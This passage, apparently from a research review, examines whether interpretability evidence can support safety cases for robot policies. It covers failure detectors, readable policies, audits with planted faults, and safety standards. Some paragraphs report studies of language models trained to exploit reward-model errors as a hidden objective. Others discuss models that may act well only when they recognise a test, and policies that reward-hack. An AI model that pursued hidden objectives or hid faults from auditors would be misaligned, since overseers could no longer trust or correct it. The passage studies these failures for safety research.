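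Choi and colleagues judged the programs only by their rollouts and proved nothing about them. A proof should be easier than for a camera-based policy, because the code receives positions as numbers, so engineers can write down the set of possible inputs. But the proof would cover only the code's commands, not the movements of the neural policy that carries them out. On one task, that policy missed its hand targets by 4 centimetres and knocked the box off its stand. Even if the code never sends a hand to within 10 centimetres of a person, an error of that size could bring it within 6. Engineers would need a proven limit on the tracking error, and the network that determines this error is no easier to read than before. They would also have to trust the system that measures the positions, which was motion capture in the physical tests.

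### What readability costs

The trade-off between readability and performance is hard to measure because there is no agreed measure of readability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares about 40,000 distilled policies using two substitutes, policy size and the time a computer needs to work out one action. More readable policies, by these measures, did not always perform worse, and no type of policy offered the best compromise on every task. The researchers also timed proofs about single decisions, for example that a simulated lunar lander never pushes itself downwards when close to the ground. For neural networks, the proof time fell exponentially as the policies became more readable. This supports the hope that readable policies are easier to verify, though size and speed are weak evidence of whether a person would understand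 the policy.

A policy can be completely explicit and still be too long to read. Few people could follow a single drone tree with its 1,800 questions, let alone five interacting trees. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, therefore simplify extracted trees one edit at a time. After each edit, they rerun the policy and keep the change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become meaningfully worse.

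This is a sensible way to shorten a tree, but the test measures only task reward. A branch that makes a robot stop when a child runs in front of it may be used once in a million runs, so removing it would barely change the average reward. Engineers who simplify a policy this way should verify the final version, even if they had already proved the original tree safe.

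## Does looking inside find faults that behavioural tests miss?

If a robot arm slows down only for people in orange vests, a tester in a blue shirt could expose the fault without looking inside the arm's policy. For safety, understanding a policy is worth the effort only if it reveals faults that the same effort spent on testing would have missed or found later. Researchers have rarely compared the two approaches directly, and nobody seems to have done so for a robot policy with a known fault.

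### What a fair comparison would need

Suppose a research group trains 40 policies for the drawer task and gives 20 of them a fault. Opening the wrong drawer would be a suitable fault, because Luo and colleagues have shown that training on Robometer's scores makes it more common. Two teams, who know neither what the fault is nor which policies have it, then judge whether each policy is faulty. One team may only run the policies, while the other may also examine their weights and activations.

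Both teams need the same number of rollouts, computing time and working hours. Rollouts count because internal methods use them too, and a team that trains a probe on 1,000 recorded rollouts could also have watched them for faults. The organisers must count false alarms, since a team that calls every policy faulty will find all 20 faults. They should also ask for a description of each fault precise enough for someone else to trigger it, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no answers right.

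The result would depend heavily on how often the fault appears. If a policy opens the wrong drawer in 10 per cent of rollouts, a tester has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it within 29 rollouts, and looking inside the policy can hardly improve on that. If the fault needs a condition that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, random testing takes about 300,000 rollouts for the same chance. A good experiment would include both kinds of fault, because internal methods could help most with the rare ones.

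### Detecting a failure while it happens

Most of the relevant robot studies try to predict from a policy's activations whether the current rollout will fail. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a detector called MIND for three VLAs trained by imitation. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and matched the features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature was active. They then checked the names on rollouts they hadn't used to choose them, which is stricter than naming features from their strongest examples alone.

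MIND tracks how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. It raises an alarm when this record looks more like past failures than past successes. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance). The percentages are the share of successful rollouts that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and tasks | Named features | All activations |
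|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π₀.₅, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π₀.₅, physical robot, stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π₀.₅, physical robot, cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

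The named features therefore detect failures about as well as the full activations. On the simulated π₀.₅ tasks, MIND caught 99 per cent of the failures, typically 10 time steps after they began. On the physical robot, the uncertainty was so large that neither detector was clearly better than chance, although the best of several variants caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task, with one false alarm in eight successes.

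Neither column shows whether an observer without access to the activations could have done just as well. The only comparison that ignored the activations was a rule that raises an alarm once a rollout has lasted longer than 95 per cent of the successful ones. This is a very weak baseline, and on π₀.₅ it reacted 158 steps after the failure began. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a detector that uses the gripper's path or the camera images, although one could recognise many of the named concepts, such as whether the robot is holding the bowl.

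The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned MIND's record into a short diagnosis, which named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. A feature's name can also mislead people about its effect. In π₀.₅, one feature accurately predicted when the arm was about to move in a certain direction, but holding it at a high value pushed the arm the other way and cut the share of steps in the predicted direction from 36 to 6 per cent.

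### Warnings that come in time

An alarm helps only if someone can still prevent the failure. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured this for OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks. They returned the simulator to saved moments in each failed rollout and let the policy try again several times from there. The point of no return was the moment after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10 per cent. They then trained a detector on sparse autoencoder features and varied its alarm threshold:

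| Threshold | Successful rollouts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

About half of the rollouts in this experiment failed. If a policy instead failed once in 100 rollouts and the detector's rates at the middle threshold stayed the same, the detector would give 55 timely warnings and about 2,475 false alarms in 10,000 rollouts. An operator would probably soon start to ignore it.

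It is also unclear how much the detector learned about the policy's decisions. Rogers and colleagues averaged the first layer's activations over the image, and at that layer the network has done little more than take in the camera image. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. OpenVLA succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, but in 80 per cent of attempts to put a book in a caddy. A detector that only identified the task would therefore beat the study's only baseline without activations, which always predicted the more common outcome at each time step. A fairer baseline would use the camera image, or even just the name of the task.

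The same study identified individual features associated with failure. Of the 30 rollouts in which one of these features was most active, 29 failed. In the recordings, the robot stood almost still next to the object it should have picked up, which anyone watching would also have noticed.

Gu, Ju and colleagues tested SAFE, a detector they introduced in 2025, against stronger baselines. SAFE learns from a VLA's activations across many tasks, while these baselines use only the actions a policy proposes, for instance by measuring how much they vary when the policy computes them several times. SAFE did better overall, which is some evidence that activations contain information about coming failures that the actions don't. But Rogers and colleagues point out that SAFE's warning times are counted back from the end of the rollout, so an alarm that looks early might still come after the robot could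 no longer avoid failing.

Even an excellent detector would not verify a policy before deployment. It assesses each rollout using evidence from that rollout, so it can't show what the policy would do in untested conditions. It also learns from recorded failures. In the cup-stacking task, the best version of MIND detected all six failures with the second cup but none of the four with the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the detector had learned to recognise. A policy that smoothly opens the wrong drawer might not trigger an alarm if its activations look like those of a normal success. An alarm 10 steps after a failure begins may also come too late if the failure is a collision.

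### Letting an explanation choose the tests

Before deployment, an explanation could instead tell engineers where to look for failures. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Two had to reach a goal without hitting anything, and a third gave insulin to a simulated patient.

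The researchers grouped similar states from recorded behaviour and drew each policy as a graph, with labels such as "near the start" on the groups and "moving east" on the arrows between them. Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in such graphs, checked whether the agent was likely enough to reach its goal safely. The researchers also trained a second network, the risk critic, to estimate how much harm each action would cause. Their search began in the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. When it reached a state similar to many in the recordings, it altered that state to make it less like them.

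Unlike most of the failure detectors, this method was compared with purely behavioural ones given the same budget of 100 episodes. The guided search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in an open area with obstacles, more than either rival search. On the insulin task, a rival search called DRLFuzz found the most, with 100, but its violations were much more similar to the recorded data.

These counts need some caution because the risk critic both helped to guide the search and was used to judge its success: a state counted as a violation when the critic's estimate passed a threshold. The guided search also alters states directly, so it may reach some that would never occur in use. And since the graph summarises recorded behaviour, even a clear advantage would not show that looking inside the network helps.

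Le and colleagues repaired agents with a safety shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either environment, but the guided search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the open area. If the risk critic was right about even a few of these, the readable graph passed a formal check while the agent remained unsafe. Before the repair, the graph matched the policy's actions in only 51 per cent of maze states and 83 per cent of open-area states. Le and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that their method rarely misses a violation, but it assumes that the graph contains every unsafe path or marks the path's starting point as risky, and that assumption is much of what engineers would need to establish.

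*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* examines the network itself, in states that Storm has already checked against a safety property. The researchers feed these states to the policy and measure the correlation between the activations of each pair of neurons. They then build a graph that connects the neurons by these correlations. To find the most central neurons, they use PageRank, which gives a neuron a high score if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons. They can repeat this for different sets of states, such as those where the choice of action matters a lot and those where it matters little.

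This may help engineers decide which neurons to study first. It can't reveal a violation that Storm missed, because Storm has already determined whether the property holds. Two neurons can be correlated just because both respond to the same input, so engineers would still have to intervene on a central neuron to find out whether it keeps the agent safe.

### Can people check what they can read?

The case for readable policies assumes that a person who can read a rule can judge whether it is safe. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with temporal-logic specifications, like the earlier rule about the conference room. They showed 62 adults a small grid on which a blue player had to fetch a flag, bring it home and avoid any red players. Each specification restricted the blue player's plans, and participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether some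 could lose, or whether no plan could obey it. Each participant judged 30 cases, presented as formulas, indented English or decision trees.

On average, the participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50. The participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. This habit would be especially dangerous in a safety reviewer, who could miss the plans that end in a collision.

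Participants who knew formal methods tended to score slightly higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. The study also included a review of 25 papers that claim such specifications are interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

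Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help participants. Some had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. Part of this group also had a program check whether their paths obeyed the specification. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 62 per cent with neither aid, 66 with the drawing exercise, and 67 with the exercise and the program, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is not very surprising, since three winning paths can't rule out a fourth that loses.

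In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues showed 270 people videos of agents trained by reinforcement learning, along with risk and reward estimates for particular moments, a graph of the whole policy, or both. Participants then had to say what an agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. With both the estimates and the graph, they answered 77 per cent of questions correctly for agents with a safety mechanism and 60 per cent for unprotected agents under attack. They did equally well on the unprotected agents with the graph alone. Every participant saw at least one of these explanations as well as the videos, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

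The tasks were simple grids and navigation problems, and most of the participants weren't engineers. A professional with a week to work might do much better. But a real specification or extracted tree would be far longer than those in these studies, so engineers should not treat a reviewer's approval as a check on its own. They can use a solver to look for the losing plan and have people judge whether the rule itself is right.

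### Planted faults in other networks

Research on networks that classify images or write text has come closer to the fair comparison. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes the network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears in the picture, much as the orange vests triggered the arm's braking. They tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influence the answer. The tools often failed to point out the trigger even when given images that contained it, and an engineer with only ordinary images would find the task harder.

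In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a fault closely related to machine-generated rewards. They taught a language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model. Three discovered the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The only model in the exercise was faulty, so the exercise also couldn't measure how often a team would report a fault in a sound model.

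*AuditBench* (2026) provides a broader comparison. An AI agent used various sets of tools to investigate 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only question it from outside, such as a second model that writes many different prompts. Some tools that gave good results by themselves did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. This suggests that researchers should test whether a robot interpretability tool helps investigators find more faults, not just how accurately it reads a known quantity.

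The design of these exercises would transfer to controllers more easily than the results would. An auditor can ask a language model about its behaviour and read the answer, and can search its features for suspicious words. A controller outputs joint speeds, not text. But a collision is much easier to define than a hidden objective, and a simulator can rerun a situation with only one thing changed.

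People investigating a reward-trained controller might gain most from access to the reward, which plays much of the role that training data otherwise would. For example, Luo and colleagues were able to predict which errors would grow, without looking inside any policy. A fair test should therefore give some teams the reward model but not the weights. Otherwise, interpretability could get credit for something a team learned elsewhere, which was the problem with the language-model exercise.

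Even unlimited access might not be enough, because theory allows for hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of a network can find.

### The dispute over relying on interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much safety should depend on these methods. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sets the ambitious goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, using interpretability like a brain scan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that knowing how a model works could let people infer what it would do in situations they can't test directly. This is also the best reason to look inside a controller, since engineers will never test every combination of load, lighting and human movement.

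Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued against depending on interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), mainly because current methods leave part of every network unexplained. Failing to find a fault therefore doesn't show that there is none. He expects behavioural methods to be unreliable too, and wants to use both as overlapping safeguards. Later in 2025, he and his colleagues proposed judging interpretability methods by measurable tasks and against simple alternatives, which most of the robot studies have yet to do. Barez and colleagues see a need for mechanistic guarantees that researchers can't yet provide.

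Much of this dispute concerns language models that might behave well because they recognise a test. Current robot policies give little reason for that worry. The arm that responds to orange vests, for example, will fail as soon as a tester wears something else. Behavioural evidence is therefore more trustworthy for such controllers than for a model that could conceal its aims, which removes one argument for looking inside. Amodei's argument about untested situations still fully applies.

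Nanda's objection also holds, because the tiny part of OpenVLA's activations that the features missed mattered a great deal to its success. An engineer who finds a feature for orange vests can confirm the fault within minutes by putting on a blue shirt. But finding no such feature doesn't rule out that the policy relies on vests, because the dependence may lie in the part of the activations that the features miss.

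## What evidence would a pre-deployment safety case need?

An explanation that covers only part of a network can't show on its own that a robot is safe. Engineers can still use it in a safety case alongside other kinds of incomplete evidence, as long as they state which claim each piece supports.

The main claim in a safety case for an arm that opens kitchen drawers might be that it will not injure anyone while it works at the cabinet. The engineers break this into smaller claims, for example that the arm stops before it hits a person and that it opens only the drawer the user asked for. Evidence for the stopping claim could include measured braking distances. The argument explains why this evidence is good enough, perhaps because the engineers measured the distances with the heaviest load the arm will carry. They also write down their assumptions, such as that the cabinet is fixed in place,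 so that if someone later puts the cabinet on wheels, a reader can find every claim that depends on that assumption.

### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), turns this idea into a process with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template that engineers fill in with their own evidence.

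Much of the early work is turning requirements for the whole system into requirements for the network. In one example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. For the network, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The engineers then have to justify why meeting the network's requirement helps the car meet its requirement.

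In the verification stage, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement at least once. The template allows testing, formal proof, and other approaches that the engineers justify with an argument and evidence. Evidence about the policy's internals could provide an additional argument alongside the tests, although the template doesn't mention mechanistic interpretability.

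Hawkins and colleagues come close to it in a few places. Their examples of test evidence include measures of which neurons activate, which can help testers find unusual inputs. They also suggest that experts evaluate a system's explanations where interpretability matters for safety, as when clinicians review the image map from a retinal diagnosis system. But a list of active neurons doesn't show what the neurons do, and a clinician can find a map helpful without knowing how the network computed it. During deployment, they require engineers to monitor the model's internal states for signs of error, much as the failure detectors for VLAs do.

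AMLAS was mainly written for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data by acting, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan. They record the reward function in a log, and the verification team looks for situations that could reveal reward hacking. With a machine-generated reward, it would make sense to also log the exact reward code or reward model and any known errors in its scores.

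This adaptation, AMLAS-RL, has no interpretability step. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

| Check | Goal reached | Average time in risky zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
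| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification team's 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification team's 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Probabilistic model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement until the verification team started it close to the obstacle, where it missed two. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to an earlier stage. The example shows the value of a test plan that the developers haven't seen, but its numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the table gives averages, so some missions may have exceeded the limit even in the rows that seem to pass. With 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent interval around 60.2 per cent runs from about 57 to 63, so the vehicle may reach its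 goal in fewer than 60 per cent of missions.

The published formulas for the formal properties also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense only with the codes swapped back. But it shows why Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to justify every translation of a requirement into a formal property.

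### Looking for hazards with RL-STPA

Engineers have to identify hazards before they can argue that they have controlled them. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, analysts treat accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. They list the losses they want to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to those losses, and the control actions that would be unsafe in some context. They then work out why the controller might take such an action.

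A neural policy has no separate modules to analyse, so *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) divides the policy's mission into phases and tests each one under disturbances such as wind or sensor noise. Analysts may define the phases by grouping states in which the policy has similar activation patterns. In the loss-scenario step, they investigate why the policy fails, using interpretability techniques to find critical decision points. This step is the clearest place for evidence from the policy's internals in any of these methods.

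However, the case study doesn't report using it. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning and flew it past an obstacle 20 times at each wind speed. It succeeded in every flight in still air, 95 per cent of flights at 4.5 metres per second and 55 per cent at 9. From the flight paths, they attribute the failures in the stronger wind mainly to avoidance movements that were too weak or too strong, but this doesn't explain why the policy produced those movements. The policy might encode the distance to the obstacle inaccurately, or it might encode the distance accurately but fail to correct for drift. A probe followed by an intervention could help distinguish between these causes.

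They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. The evidence doesn't support this. One failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 per cent, and even in still air the drone came closer to the obstacle than the 0.25 metres their own safety constraint allows. They describe further training to address both problems but leave the results to future work. They also acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every way the drone might fail.

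### What standards and law ask for

AMLAS and RL-STPA are voluntary. Manufacturers also have to comply with the law, and they often use international standards to show that they do.

ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots and their installation, includes speed limits, force limits and protective stops, which a manufacturer can apply without explaining how a neural network chooses its commands. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI in or around safety functions and treats transparency and explainability as factors that affect risk. It is a technical report, so it can only offer guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can impose requirements.

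In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The briefing says that, under the regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. An arm that opens the wrong drawer has arguably gone beyond its task, even though it stays within its movement space.

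The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would also have imposed its high-risk duties directly on machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now add corresponding duties to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Those duties must reflect the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

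The Omnibus also clarifies that an AI system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A policy that only opens drawers could therefore count as one, though it is high-risk only if the product also needs an independent conformity assessment.

Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery now has no AI-specific duties until the delegated acts arrive. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right, but the gap is smaller than the objection suggests, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products don't apply until 2 August 2028 either. Workers would lose protection if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker duties.

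Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation requires a mechanistic explanation of a network before a product can be sold. The closest requirement is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. A manufacturer could probably satisfy this with good instructions and clear warnings. The manufacturer can also submit evidence about the network's internal workings, but assessors have no agreed way to weigh it.

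### What an internal claim would have to show

The table below is a proposal for what would make internal evidence convincing, since neither the methods nor the laws specify this. It draws on the strengths and weaknesses of the studies in the earlier sections. It is not part of any standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Evidence | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| A stated mechanism | A vague claim, such as "the policy understands the instruction", fits almost any result |
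| Interventions that change behaviour as predicted | A probe can find information that the policy never uses |
| Predictions registered before tests in new conditions | People can adjust an explanation afterwards to fit results they already know |
| A bound on what the explanation omits | Even a very small omitted part can matter a great deal, as it did in OpenVLA |
| Confirmation on hardware | The physical robot may reach states that the simulator never produced |
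| A repeat after retraining | The next training run may produce a policy that works differently |

Existing studies meet some of these conditions. Grant and colleagues, for example, made a VLA switch tasks by editing its activations. No published study of a robot policy appears to meet all six.

### A worked claim about a drawer

Suppose a robot arm faces a cabinet with three drawers, and the top one contains knives. Its policy is a VLA trained first on demonstrations and then on scores from a learned reward model. The engineers want to claim that the policy selects the drawer named in the instruction.

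A safety case first needs a precise claim. The claim could be that, for every approved wording and with each drawer anywhere from closed to 10 centimetres open, the first drawer the arm moves by more than 20 millimetres is the one the user named. If the arm opens no drawer, it has failed its task but has not selected the wrong drawer.

In the proposed mechanism, the instruction produces a pattern of activations that represents "top", "middle" or "bottom". Later layers combine this pattern with the live camera image to find the right handle, and nothing else affects the choice. At least two other explanations are plausible. The arm might reach for a drawer that is already open, which a reward model like Robometer could have encouraged, or for the height at which it usually found the named drawer in training. The engineers therefore need to test the arm in conditions where these explanations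 predict different results. In this table, the instruction always names the middle drawer.

| Condition | Proposed mechanism | Goes for an open drawer | Goes to the usual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top drawer partly open | Middle | Top | Middle |
| Cabinet lowered by the height of one drawer, all closed | Middle | No clear prediction | Top |
| Cabinet lowered by the height of one drawer, bottom drawer partly open | Middle | Bottom | Top |

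The last condition is the most useful because each explanation predicts a different drawer. The engineers write down these predictions before testing begins. An independent team then adds conditions that the developers don't know about, as in AMLAS-RL.

**Interventions.** The engineers record the activation pattern for each instruction and insert it into runs with a different instruction. If they insert the pattern for "top" into a run with the instruction "middle", the arm should open the top drawer. They insert the pattern at an early layer, because an edit near the output might just replay the old movement. They also move the cabinet 15 centimetres after making the recording, so the arm can succeed only by using the live image. As controls, they insert random patterns of the same size and patterns from other runs with the same instruction, neither of which should change the arm's choice.

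Three drawers give six combinations of instruction and inserted pattern. With 50 simulated rollouts each, the engineers need 300 rollouts plus the controls. They might require the arm to open the predicted drawer in at least 45 of the 50 rollouts for every combination. For any one combination, an edit that worked 97 per cent of the time would fail less than once in 100 attempts, while one that worked only 80 per cent of the time would still pass about once in 20. The threshold is a judgement, but the engineers have to choose it before they see the results.

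To find out what the explanation leaves out, the engineers keep the pattern fixed and replace the other activations that come from the instruction with values from differently worded instructions. They also replace activations that encode which drawers are open, since these shouldn't affect the choice. If 1,000 such replacements never change the selected drawer, the omitted activations change it in at most about 0.3 per cent of cases like those sampled. This bound is only statistical. A worst-case bound would require a proof, which nobody can yet produce for a network of this size, so this part of the evidence would remain incomplete.

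On the physical arm, the engineers could run each of the six edits 10 times, at low speed and with the knives removed. They would then run the unedited policy 120 times in the condition where all three explanations disagree. If it never selects the wrong drawer, its error rate in that condition is probably below 2.5 per cent. Finally, they would retrain the policy from several random starting points and repeat the analysis. If they find the same mechanism every time, they can reasonably expect it after the next update too, though they must still check the weights they ship.

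The claim is false if the unedited policy selects the wrong drawer in even one rollout under the stated conditions. The proposed mechanism is wrong if inserting the pattern for "top" doesn't redirect the arm, or if the arm reaches for the cabinet's old position. In that case the policy might still have passed every ordinary test, but the engineers couldn't use their explanation to argue that it will behave well in other conditions.

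On the real arm, the policies that Luo and colleagues trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of trials. If this policy had the same fault at the same rate, ordinary testing would very probably reveal it within a dozen trials. Examining the policy's internals is therefore worth the effort only if it exposes a rarer fault or supports a conclusion about conditions that the tests left out.

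Even a complete success would establish only which drawer the arm chooses. Behavioural tests must still cover how hard it pulls, whether its gripper slips, whether it stops when someone's hand is in the drawer, and side effects that the reward left out, such as knocking over a glass. The overall failure rate must also be estimated from rollouts, and a record without failures can only put a statistical upper bound on it.

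### Limiting the harm from outside

Engineers can also leave the policy unexplained and restrict what the robot can do. The simplest restriction is a speed limit in the motor controller. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so if the moving part has an effective mass of 5 kilograms, slowing it from 1 to 0.25 metres per second reduces the energy from 2.5 to about 0.16 joules. A force limit restricts how hard the arm can press on someone it has trapped. Both limits work however the policy was trained, even if the reward was faulty.

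A separate safety system can also stop the arm when a person comes too close. Ignoring measurement errors, the distance at which it must react is:

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + arm's speed × reaction time + braking distance

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.5 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm then takes 0.2 seconds and 10 centimetres to stop, the person covers 0.45 metres and the arm covers 0.2 metres, so the required separation is 0.65 metres. Engineers can certify this kind of stop with established methods because it relies on sensors, brakes and simple logic. Hawkins and colleagues note that such conventional backups may reduce how much the safety case has to show about the learned component.

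A shield is more selective because it replaces only actions that fail a safety check. Wan and colleagues survey some checks that use reachability analysis to test a planned path for collisions, and others that use a barrier certificate. Both kinds need accurate information about the robot and its surroundings, and a safe alternative to the rejected action. A robot arm can usually stop, but a drone that switches off its motors will fall. Senczyszyn and colleagues add that shields have trouble with behaviour their designers did not anticipate.

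Other systems monitor the policy for signs of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress on the task, without needing examples of past failures. An arm that smoothly opens the wrong drawer behaves consistently, so only the progress check could catch the error, and only if the model running that check can tell the drawers apart.

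These protections work best against hazards that engineers can describe by speed, force or distance. They don't prevent the arm from choosing the wrong object. It could open the knife drawer in front of a child while moving slowly, pulling gently and keeping clear of everyone. A robot that hands a patient the wrong medicine could also stay within all its physical limits.

Electric locks would be a simpler solution for the cabinet than interpretability. Engineers could fit one to each drawer and have a basic program release only the drawer the user selected. Even a policy that always reached for the top drawer could then open it only when the user had asked for it. This works because the cabinet has three known drawers and the user can choose between them with a button. A robot that fetches medicine from a crowded shelf can't rely on such locks, because something has to recognise the right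 bottle. If that is another learned visual model, it may confuse the same bottles that the reward model confused during training.
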